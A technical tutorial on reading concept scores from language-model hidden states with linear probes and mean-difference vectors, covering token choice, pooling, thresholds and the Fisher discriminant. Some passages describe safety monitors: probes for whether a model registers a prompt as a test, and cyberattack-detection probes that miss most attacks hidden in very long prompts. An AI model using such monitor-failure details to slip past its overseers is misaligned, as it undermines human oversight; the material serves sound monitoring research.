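# Linear probes and mean-difference vectors as readouts of a concept score at the final token of a language model

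## What a concept score is

A concept score is a number that measures how strongly a concept, such as truth, toxicity or positive sentiment, is present in a text. Researchers compute it by taking the dot product of a vector from a language model's internal state and a fixed direction that stands for the concept. They use these scores to study how models represent meaning and to check for unwanted traits before a model replies.

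In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B many true and false sentences, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." For each sentence, they recorded the model's layer 15 vector at the closing full stop, h. They then computed a vector w that points from the average h of the false sentences to the average h of the true ones. A sentence's concept score is the dot product w·h, found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A higher score means that h lies further in the true direction. With only three entries, h = (2, −1, 3) and w = (1, 2, 0.5) would give a score of 2 − 2 + 1.5 = 1.5.

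### From a sentence to a hidden state

A language model first cuts a text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector already there. This running sum is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state:

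h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here e is the embedding, and a_j and m_j are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer j at that token. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, the score w·h is the sum of the embedding's contribution, w·e, and one contribution from each block, w·a_j or w·m_j.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, points out that every block computes its output from the sum so far by non-linear steps. If someone adds a vector at layer 10, all the later terms change too, and no simple rule predicts how. The sum correctly accounts for a score after the fact, but it doesn't guarantee that linear methods will work on a transformer, so they have to be judged by their results.

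Attention in these models is causal, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The hidden state at "Tokyo", for example, cannot depend on whether "Japan" or "Poland" follows. The closing full stop comes after every word of the claim, so it is a natural place to read a score for the whole sentence. Similarly, the last token of a prompt is a natural place to read a score for the whole prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are mean-difference vectors for character traits. The projection of the hidden state at the last prompt token onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the reply will express the trait.

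After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state h with a fixed output vector u for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token. The difference between the logits of "queen" and "king" is therefore h·(u_queen − u_king), which has the same form as a concept score. The model's output depends directly on this difference. A score at layer 15 has no such direct connection to the output, because many non-linear layers come in between.

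### Training a linear probe

Marks and Tegmark computed w from two averages. The other common source of w is a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced these probes to take measurements at many points in an image classifier. To train a probe, one runs labelled examples through a frozen model, stores the hidden states, and fits a classifier to them. For a yes-or-no concept, the classifier is p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and b is an offset. Training adjusts w and b so that p matches the labels as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

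### The score of one text and the accuracy of a probe

Each text gets its own concept score, and the scale is arbitrary because doubling w doubles every score. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent builds concept directions from contrasting sentences. The paper treats the sign of a score as showing which side of the concept a text is on, and its size as showing how strongly. But zero marks the border between the two sides only if someone has centred the hidden states suitably or fitted an offset. Otherwise, true and false sentences might all score above zero, for example.

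Accuracy and AUROC, by contrast, describe a whole dataset. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) describes two distributions of scores, one where the concept is present and one where it is absent. AUROC is the probability that a random score from the first is higher than a random score from the second. If two true sentences score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even when it is 0.95, one has to look at the distributions to judge whether a score of 1.5 is high.

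An AUROC depends on the direction and the dataset as well as the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model registers that a prompt is a test. Noël built 36 directions per model by varying the phrases that announced an evaluation or ordinary use, while keeping the task text identical. For each direction, Noël recorded the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, with hidden states averaged over the prompt. Across four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this distance and model size was +0.94 for one pair of phrasings and −0.82 for another. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the distance. Four models are few for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

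### The linear representation hypothesis

Reading a concept with a dot product makes sense only if the concept corresponds to a direction. The general claim that concepts do so is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three different claims under that name:

- **Subspace.** Pairs that differ only in the concept differ along a common line. The step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
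- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the value of the concept from the hidden state.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts as they were.

At the last layer, the subspace claim implies a form of the measurement claim. If u_queen − u_king = αg for some α > 0, then the log-odds of "queen" over "king", given that the next word is one of the two, equal the difference of their logits, h·(u_queen − u_king) = α(h·g). If every other male–female pair also differs by a positive multiple of g, then g works as a probe for all these pairs. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a trained probe could treat Frenchness as a sign of maleness, but g would not.

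Going from measurement to intervention is harder, because the vector used to measure a concept need not be the vector that changes it. Stretching and shearing all the hidden states, with a compensating change to the output vectors, leaves every output probability the same but changes the angles between concept directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule. If an invertible matrix A turns each hidden state h into Ah, a vector v added to the hidden state becomes Av, whereas a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same scores. Both v and w are lists of numbers of the same length, but they are different mathematical objects, and converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product.

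Park and colleagues propose their causal inner product as that choice. They require that two concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it expresses, have inner product zero. Given enough such concepts, this inner product maps the direction that reads a concept onto the direction that changes it, which connects the three versions of the hypothesis. They estimate it using the covariance matrix C of the output vectors over the vocabulary, which makes C⁻¹g the vector to add. In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, word pairs shared a direction for 26 of 27 concepts, all except the relation of a thing to its part. The French–Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not.

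The theory is often cited, but its proofs cover only the last layer, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. The theory also requires pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pairs. The theory therefore does not cover the score for the Tokyo sentence, which is a truth score at layer 15, an intermediate layer.

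Much of the field nevertheless assumes the hypothesis is true. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They sorted a selection of these by how each used the hypothesis. Their table lists 38 papers that invoke it to justify a method such as probing or steering, two that test it statistically, 11 that give supporting examples, and six that give counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Several papers appear in more than one category. Where the hypothesis fails for some model and layer, measurements made there remain valid, but there is less reason to choose a linear tool. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim name one model, one location, one concept and one dataset, so that an experiment could refute it. They also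 note that the proofs concern the last layer, while researchers usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that this mismatch is unexplained.

### Why a simple readout

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, doesn't assume that a concept is linear, but it can learn to compute the concept on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that as long as the hidden states preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. High accuracy would then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents.

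Hewitt and Liang tested how much probes memorise using ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, and also on a control task that gave each word type a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. On the real task, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a neural probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the neural probe 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural one. The linear result is therefore better evidence about ELMo, though 71.2% on random labels shows that linear probes can also memorise a good deal.

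Alain and Bengio's work gives a second reason. A layer can't add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, but their probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, still improved with depth, from 99% error at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. The layers changed the form of the information, and a linear probe is much more sensitive to that form than a sufficiently flexible one. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. A flexible probe could have computed colour from ownership and whose turn it was, which would have hidden that the model encodes stones by ownership.

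*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes this argument. It objects that the control task hardly resembles language, because the task gives "love" one fixed label though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. On its information-theoretic view, a more expressive probe gives a better estimate of whether the information is there at all. That is right, and a failed linear probe never shows that a concept is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes a middle course and counts the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. For a concept score, the linear restriction seems the better default, because the aim is to learn what the model has already made easy to read rather than everything it encodes. The restriction doesn't remove the effect of prompt wording, however. A mean-difference vector has almost no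 capacity to memorise, but Noël's results still changed with the wording of the prompts used to compute it.

### What a good score leaves open

A direction may track something other than truth even if it gives the Tokyo sentence a high score and separates true from false city sentences almost perfectly. Marks and Tegmark found that in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the log-probability of a city sentence correlated with its truth at 0.85, so a direction that tracks how probable the text is would do well on this dataset. When they inserted "not" into the sentences, the correlation was −0.63, so the same direction would mostly get them wrong.

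The total also can't be used to tell what in the model produced it, because quite different combinations of terms can add up to the same number. Each block contributes a term at the full stop, but some of those terms contain information that attention brought in from "Tokyo" and "Japan".

Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model forms a representation, which a probe can test, from whether later computation uses it, which requires intervening on the hidden state to test. The researcher calculates w·h outside the model, and the later layers may or may not depend on the component of h along w.

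## Reading the score at the final token

Reading a concept score requires choosing how to format the text, which token and layer supply h, and how high a score must be to count as "present". Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made fairly typical choices. They scored truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3). For truthfulness, each text was a question after "Q:" and a candidate answer after "A:", with no chat formatting. For sentiment, each text was the first 120 words of a Yelp review. They ran the text through the model, took the hidden state h at its last token after one fixed layer, and computed w·h, with w scaled to length 1.

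They chose the layer in advance, at about 0.44 of the model's depth (layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA and Qwen, layer 21 of 48 in Gemma), and later tried ten depths in each model. Averaged over three concepts, the AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model, so searching would have gained them almost nothing. Picking the layer with the highest AUROC and then reporting that AUROC on the same texts makes the score look better than it is. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* avoids this by choosing the layer on validation texts and reporting results on others. The layer with the highest AUROC may not be the layer where the score rises most, or the one where removing the direction does the most damage.

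### Dot product, cosine and centring

The dot product w·h measures how far the hidden state h extends along w, so it grows with the length of h. The cosine, cos(w, h) = w·h / (‖w‖‖h‖), divides out that length and measures how closely h points in the direction of w. The two can rank texts differently. Suppose w = (1, 0), text A has the hidden state (3, 4) and text B has (2, 0). The dot products are 3 and 2, so A ranks higher. The hidden states have lengths 5 and 2, so the cosines are 3/5 = 0.6 and 2/2 = 1, and B ranks higher.

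Some researchers first subtract a baseline mean m, the average hidden state over a set of reference texts. This shifts every dot product by the same amount, because w·(h − m) = w·h − w·m, so rankings and AUROC don't change. Cosine rankings can change, however. With m = (1, 4), the states in the example become (2, 0) and (1, −4). Their dot products are 2 and 1, still one apart, but their cosines are 1 and about 0.24, which reverses the cosine ranking. A cosine therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the baseline.

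Raw scores also depend on the scale of h, which differs between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average variance of one entry of h within a class was about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so a score that is extreme in LLaMA could be negligible in Gemma. To compare scores across models, one can divide each model's scores by their standard deviation over a common set of texts. Dividing w by its length doesn't remove the difference, because it comes from h.

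### Setting a threshold

A trained linear probe has a natural threshold, the score at which its predicted probability is 0.5. A mean-difference vector has no offset, so its threshold has to come from examples. One method is to try many thresholds on labelled validation texts and keep the one with the highest F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that have the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that get flagged). *The SuperActivator Mechanism* describes choosing a separate threshold for each concept this way.

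F1 gives no special weight to false alarms, which can make it a poor fit for a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its weighted error gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. If we ignore the last group, a strict threshold that flags 1% of ordinary traffic and misses 20% of attacks would have a weighted error of 50 × 1 + 5 × 20 = 150. A looser threshold that flags 3% and misses 10% would have a higher error, 50 × 3 + 5 × 10 = 200. With equal weights, the totals would be 21 for the strict threshold and 13 for the looser one, so the looser one would be better.

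When only one class is easy to collect, its scores can be enough to set a threshold. For a probe meant to flag questions that a model can't answer, Sadeghi and Becker set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores of questions the model had answered correctly, so the probe wrongly flags about a tenth of those questions.

### Why the last token can carry the concept

The final token is often a full stop, which by itself has nothing to do with truth or ambition. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition in passages of one to three sentences. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's embedding had close to 50% accuracy, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 81% after the first layer and was 91% at layer 15. The information about the earlier words can only have reached the last token through attention.

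A language model doesn't necessarily collect all the relevant information from a text at the final token. Later tokens can attend directly to the original words, so training favours copying information to the final token only where the copy improves some prediction. The final token's hidden state after the last layer also determines the next-word prediction, so a concept score read at that token may partly reflect the model's preparation for that prediction.

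To test a probe for unanswerable questions, Sadeghi and Becker gave each model 4,000 factual questions, allowed it to reply "I don't know", and read the score at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The score separated questions that the model failed in all six attempts from the rest, with an AUROC between 0.915 and 0.945. However, the main attempt was "I don't know" for 68% to 92% of the failed questions, depending on the model. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, a mean-difference vector from these labels therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. This makes the score useful for predicting the reply, but weaker evidence that the model represents the limits of its knowledge.

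### Information at commas and full stops

The best-known evidence on where a model stores such information concerns much smaller models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The stories end with a phrase such as "John feels very". They measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous", then copied internal values from a run with the feelings reversed into the original run while holding the attention patterns fixed.

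Replacing the values for whole phrases such as "John hates parties," reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%. So about half of the effect passed through the commas, which have no sentiment of their own. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. It also occurs at words. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads wrote the sentiment of a film review to a later occurrence of the word "movie".

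The share that passes through punctuation grew with distance. Tigges and colleagues used versions of the stories with full stops after the key phrases, and inserted irrelevant text between those phrases and the end. With no extra tokens, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens and 1.15 with 22.

Another test used real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Deleting the component along a sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while deleting the component along random directions changed it by less than 1%. Deleting the sentiment component only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half of the full loss.

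Abdelwahab and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the last full stop of a long text also carries the information gathered at earlier ones. They generated 50 stories of 32 sentences for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The concept appeared only in the two sentences that joined the paragraphs. They then read each story word by word, taking the hidden state at the newest word as if the text ended there.

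In Llama-3-8B at layer 13, the average output of the ambition probe rose above 0.5 during the two ambitious sentences and fell back below it afterwards. The other concepts and models showed similar patterns. Someone who read the score only at the end of such a story would probably conclude that the story contained no ambition. For these probes, the score at the last token reflects the current passage much more than the whole story.

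### Which token counts as the last

"The last token" is clear enough when the input is a plain statement. A chat model's input has several parts, which the chat template joins in order: a system prompt that sets the assistant's role and manner, the user's message, and a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn. In a paper, "the last token of the prompt" could mean the end of any of these parts.

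Because attention is causal, a score at the end of the system prompt is the same whatever the user goes on to ask. Scores at the end of the user's message and at the final token of the template can draw on both the system prompt and the message. The template's final token is also the same every time, so its embedding contributes the same w·e to every score, whereas a user's message might end in a question mark, a full stop or a bare word, each with its own w·e. The model also produces the first word of its reply from the template's final token, which makes it the natural place to predict the reply.

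A direction fitted at one of these positions may not work at another, so it is safer to fit and read it at the same position. Sadeghi and Becker used chat models but fitted and read their directions without the chat template. Their AUROCs may not carry over to a deployed assistant, which always uses the template.

### Persona scores at the end of a system prompt

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) computed scores at the last token of a system prompt to show people what kind of chatbot they were about to create. For each of eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, they computed a mean-difference vector b from the replies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under opposing instructions. They took the hidden state a at the last token of the user's system prompt and computed the persona score s = a·b / ‖b‖. Dividing by the length of b doesn't change how prompts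 rank within a trait, but it makes different traits easier to compare. Since the scales still differed, they also divided positive scores by the highest score they could obtain for the trait, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest, which gave a range from −1 to 1.

To choose a layer, they had another language model, Claude Haiku, write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five requested strengths. At every layer, they fitted a line relating requested strength to persona score. They kept layer 20, where the average R², the share of variance the line accounts for, was highest. R² was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

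These figures are encouraging for the first group, but they compare the score with the strength Haiku was asked to express, not with how the chatbot then behaved. They also appear to come from the same prompts that were used to select the layer, which would make them somewhat optimistic. Later, 80 people designed chatbots and guessed their traits, and Karny and colleagues report that the guesses were inaccurate for 11 of 15 traits. They judged the guesses against the persona score itself, so an error in the score could make a correct guess look wrong.

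Wording affected the scores in ways unrelated to the trait. Shorter prompts gave larger scores than longer ones with equivalent content, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise in longer prompts, but this doesn't seem to fit their formula, which uses a single token. The need for punctuation would make sense if the model gathers information at full stops, but they did not test that.

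### Last token, maximum and mean

Reading the score only at the final token discards the scores at all other tokens, so pooling methods combine the scores across tokens instead. Let s_t = w·h_t be the score at token t, where w is the probe or mean-difference vector and h_t is the hidden state. Max pooling keeps the largest s_t. Mean pooling averages the scores, which is equivalent to taking the dot product of w with the average hidden state. Learned attention pooling takes a weighted average, Σ α_t s_t. In its simplest form, the weights are α_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j), and training adjusts the vector q to give informative tokens more weight.

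Suppose the tokens of one text score 0, 0, 6, 0 and 1, while every token of another scores 2. The second text scores higher at the last token (2 against 1) and on the mean (2 against 1.4), but the first scores higher on the maximum (6 against 2). Attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 on the first text give it a pooled score of 3.7, which is also above the second text's 2.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the first three readings on held-out texts. They pooled over the tokens of the answer for truthfulness and over the whole review for sentiment. The table gives the AUROC at the last token and the change under each kind of pooling. An asterisk marks a change that remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

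| Concept and model | Last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

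Max pooling did worse in all six cases, but the comparison favours the last token. Sadeghi and Becker estimated w from last-token states and applied it to every token, where the class means and the spread within each class can differ. As they note, the lower performance shows that a last-token direction transfers poorly to other tokens, and a direction estimated from all tokens might do better. They re-estimated w for mean pooling, which makes that comparison fairer, and the differences were small. Mean pooling was slightly worse for truthfulness and perhaps slightly better for sentiment, which a reviewer expresses throughout a review.

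*The SuperActivator Mechanism* reports nearly the opposite for max pooling. With linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the last token did about as well as a random token. On the essays of the PERSUADE dataset, both had an F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.51 for mean pooling and 0.64 for max pooling. On GoEmotions, a dataset of emotional texts, F1 was 0.21 for the last token, 0.19 for a random token, 0.28 for mean pooling and 0.45 for max pooling.

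The two studies measured different kinds of property. A TruthfulQA answer is true or false as a whole, and its truth may not be settled until the answer is complete. In the other study, a concept such as joy counted as present if it occurred anywhere in the text, and the passage containing it might end long before the last token. A last-token reading can then miss the concept, as the stories of Abdelwahab and colleagues show.

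Even within the right passage, most token scores are noisy. In one image dataset in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, where the tokens are image patches, only about 40% of the patches that showed a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it, even at the best layer. The useful evidence was in a few very high scores, and for most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of tokens with the concept exceeded.

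The paper explains these peaks with a simplified attention head that both reads and writes along the concept direction. The head changes a token's score from s_i to s_i + λ Σ α_ij s_j, where λ is the strength of the head and the weight α_ij grows with the product of the two tokens' scores. For example, if two tokens have scores 2 and 1 and the strength constants are 1, the first token puts 88% of its attention on itself and moves to 3.88. The second puts 73% on the first token and moves to 2.73. The gap between their scores grows from 1 to 1.15, and further layers can widen it. But in this equation every token attends to every other, which causal attention rules out, so it explains at most part of what happens in a language model.

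### Matching the reading to the question

The last token is a good default for a claim that is true or false as a whole, and the end of the template is better for predicting a reply. Reading the last token after each new word shows where a concept appears and fades. In the stories used by Abdelwahab and colleagues, a running mean did not show this pattern because the many unrelated words diluted the few relevant ones.

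The mean score across tokens is a better measure of how much of a text concerns a concept. If each relevant sentence raises its tokens' scores by a similar amount, the mean rises in proportion to the share of such sentences. On short passages, the mean can also be more accurate than the last token's score, as Abdelwahab and colleagues found in most layers of Llama-3-8B. Part of this accuracy comes from word choice alone, since averaging the embeddings before any layer had processed them gave 87% accuracy for ambition. A mean-pooled score is therefore weaker evidence than a last-token score that the model has combined the words into a meaning.

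Averaging also discards word order. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared sentence representations in DeepSeek-V3. They measured how often matched sentences had the same close neighbours, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical nearest neighbours). For sentences with the same grammatical pattern, this similarity was above 0.7 in all layers when they joined the last six tokens end to end, and lower, though still above 0.4, when they averaged the tokens. Averaging increased the similarity for paraphrases. In a check they describe as informal, the last token alone showed similar patterns with a weaker signal.

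Finding a short passage in a very long text is the hardest case. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. Averaging makes this almost unavoidable, because if 20 tokens score 10 and 900,000 others score 0, the mean is about 0.0002. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, because even small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up.

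The maximum avoids dilution, but false alarms become more likely as the text grows. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. When Kramár and colleagues smoothed the linear scores with a moving average and then took the maximum, they missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts. Their preferred probe, which is non-linear, takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

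All these thresholds were chosen on data without long prompts, which probably explains some of the false alarms. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Setting a threshold needs far less data than training, so it seems worth setting it on texts as long as those the probe will score.

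## How the direction is estimated

Once a researcher has fixed the text format, the token and the layer, the score w·h depends only on w, and the choice of w can matter a great deal. Sadeghi and Becker computed two different w vectors from the same labelled answers. On the same hidden states from Gemma, one gave a truthfulness AUROC of 0.60 and the other gave 0.97.

### Three estimators

Take n labelled texts and one hidden state h, with d entries, from each. With μ₁ and μ₀ as the average hidden states of the texts with and without the concept, the mean-difference vector is

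Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

The unit vector parallel to Δμ gives the largest difference between the average scores of the two classes. But how well a score separates individual texts also depends on how much the scores vary within each class.

The within-class covariance Σ describes this variation. It is a d × d matrix, computed by subtracting from each hidden state the mean of its class to get a vector δ, summing δδᵀ over all n hidden states, and dividing by n − 2. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates. Within a class, the score w·h has variance wᵀΣw.

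The Fisher discriminant is the w that maximises the squared distance between the two average scores relative to this variance, (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw). The solution, up to an arbitrary scale, is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the ratio into (u·Σ^(−1/2)Δμ)² / ‖u‖². The ratio is largest when u is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)Δμ, which makes w parallel to Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, has no such formula. Training searches step by step for the w and b whose probabilities p = σ(w·h + b) minimise the loss

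−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 if text i has the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

In one ideal case, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant give the same direction. Suppose the hidden states of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and both classes have the same covariance Σ. The log of the ratio of the two densities at h is

−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀)

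The terms quadratic in h cancel, which leaves (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h plus a constant. The log-odds of the concept are therefore linear in h, as the logistic model assumes, with weights Σ⁻¹Δμ. In this case, no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose h has only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the two classes are Gaussian and equally common, with

Δμ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]]

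Only x₁ differs between the classes on average. Within a class, x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1.6, so their correlation is 1.6 / (2 × 1) = 0.8. For instance, x₁ might reflect both the sentiment and the length of a review, while x₂ reflects only its length.

The mean-difference vector ignores x₂. For the discriminant, we need the inverse of Σ. Its determinant is 4 × 1 − 1.6² = 1.44, so

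Σ⁻¹ = (1/1.44) × [[1, −1.6], [−1.6, 4]]

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/1.44) × (2, −3.2)

This is proportional to (1, −1.6). The coordinate with no class difference gets the larger weight because x₂ helps predict the noise in x₁. In both classes, when x₂ is 1 above its mean, x₁ is on average 1.6 above its class mean. The score x₁ − 1.6x₂ subtracts this predictable part. The average scores of the two classes remain 2 apart, but the variance within each class falls from 4 to 4 − 2 × 1.6 × 1.6 + 1.6² = 1.44.

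To find the AUROC, consider the score of a random text with the concept minus the score of a random text without it. This difference is Gaussian with mean w·Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the mean difference this is Φ(2/√8) = Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. For the discriminant it is Φ(2/√2.88) = Φ(1.18), or about 0.88.

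### Filters and patterns

The weights (1, −1.6) don't show that the concept is mainly in x₂, even though x₂ has the larger weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against this inference. These researchers often train a linear classifier on recordings from many electrodes and then want to know which electrodes pick up the signal. In the paper's simplest example, one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) recover the brain signal perfectly, although the second electrode doesn't record it, so a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

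Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. Suppose one electrode records a signal plus noise and a second records only the same noise. The filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the noise, and the pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only at the first electrode. For a concept in the hidden states, the discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ is the filter and the mean difference Δμ is the pattern.

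The sign of a filter weight can be as misleading as its size. In another of their examples, the two coordinates have negatively correlated noise and only the first differs between the classes. The discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative coordinate gets a large positive weight.

They also give a formula that converts a filter into its pattern:

a = Σ_h w / (wᵀΣ_h w)

Here Σ_h is the total covariance, computed over all the hidden states without separating the classes. Each entry of a is the slope from regressing the corresponding hidden-state coordinate on the score, which is the average change in that coordinate when the score rises by 1.

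Applied to the discriminant, this formula gives back the direction of Δμ. If π is the share of texts with the concept, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the class means, Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying by the discriminant gives

Σ_h Σ⁻¹Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ] Δμ

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so the result is parallel to Δμ. In the example, π = ½, so Σ_h = [[5, 1.6], [1.6, 1]]. Multiplying it by (1, −1.6) gives (5 − 2.56, 1.6 − 1.6) = (2.44, 0). The second entry is correctly 0, since x₂ has no class difference.

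If we use the mean difference as the filter instead, the same multiplication gives Σ_h(1, 0) = (5, 1.6). The score tends to rise with x₂ as well, because it still contains the noise that the two coordinates share. So Δμ shows how the concept appears in the hidden states, but a score computed with Δμ also varies with things other than the concept.

Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction between a classifier's weights (the filter) and the signal's pattern across channels. They simulated recordings from 64 channels, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal, and trained three logistic classifiers with different penalties on large weights. Averaged over 100 datasets, the correlation between the filter and the true pattern was between 0.44 and 0.76. Converting the filters into patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the class label, which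 is proportional to the mean difference Δμ, did equally well. The filters also varied more across datasets than the patterns did.

A high cosine similarity between a probe's weight vector and another direction in the model doesn't show that the other direction carries the concept. The probe may weight that direction because doing so cancels noise.

### Changing coordinates and changing models

Filters and patterns also behave differently when an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates from h to Ah. The mean difference becomes AΔμ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so the discriminant becomes

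(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹AΔμ = (A⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ

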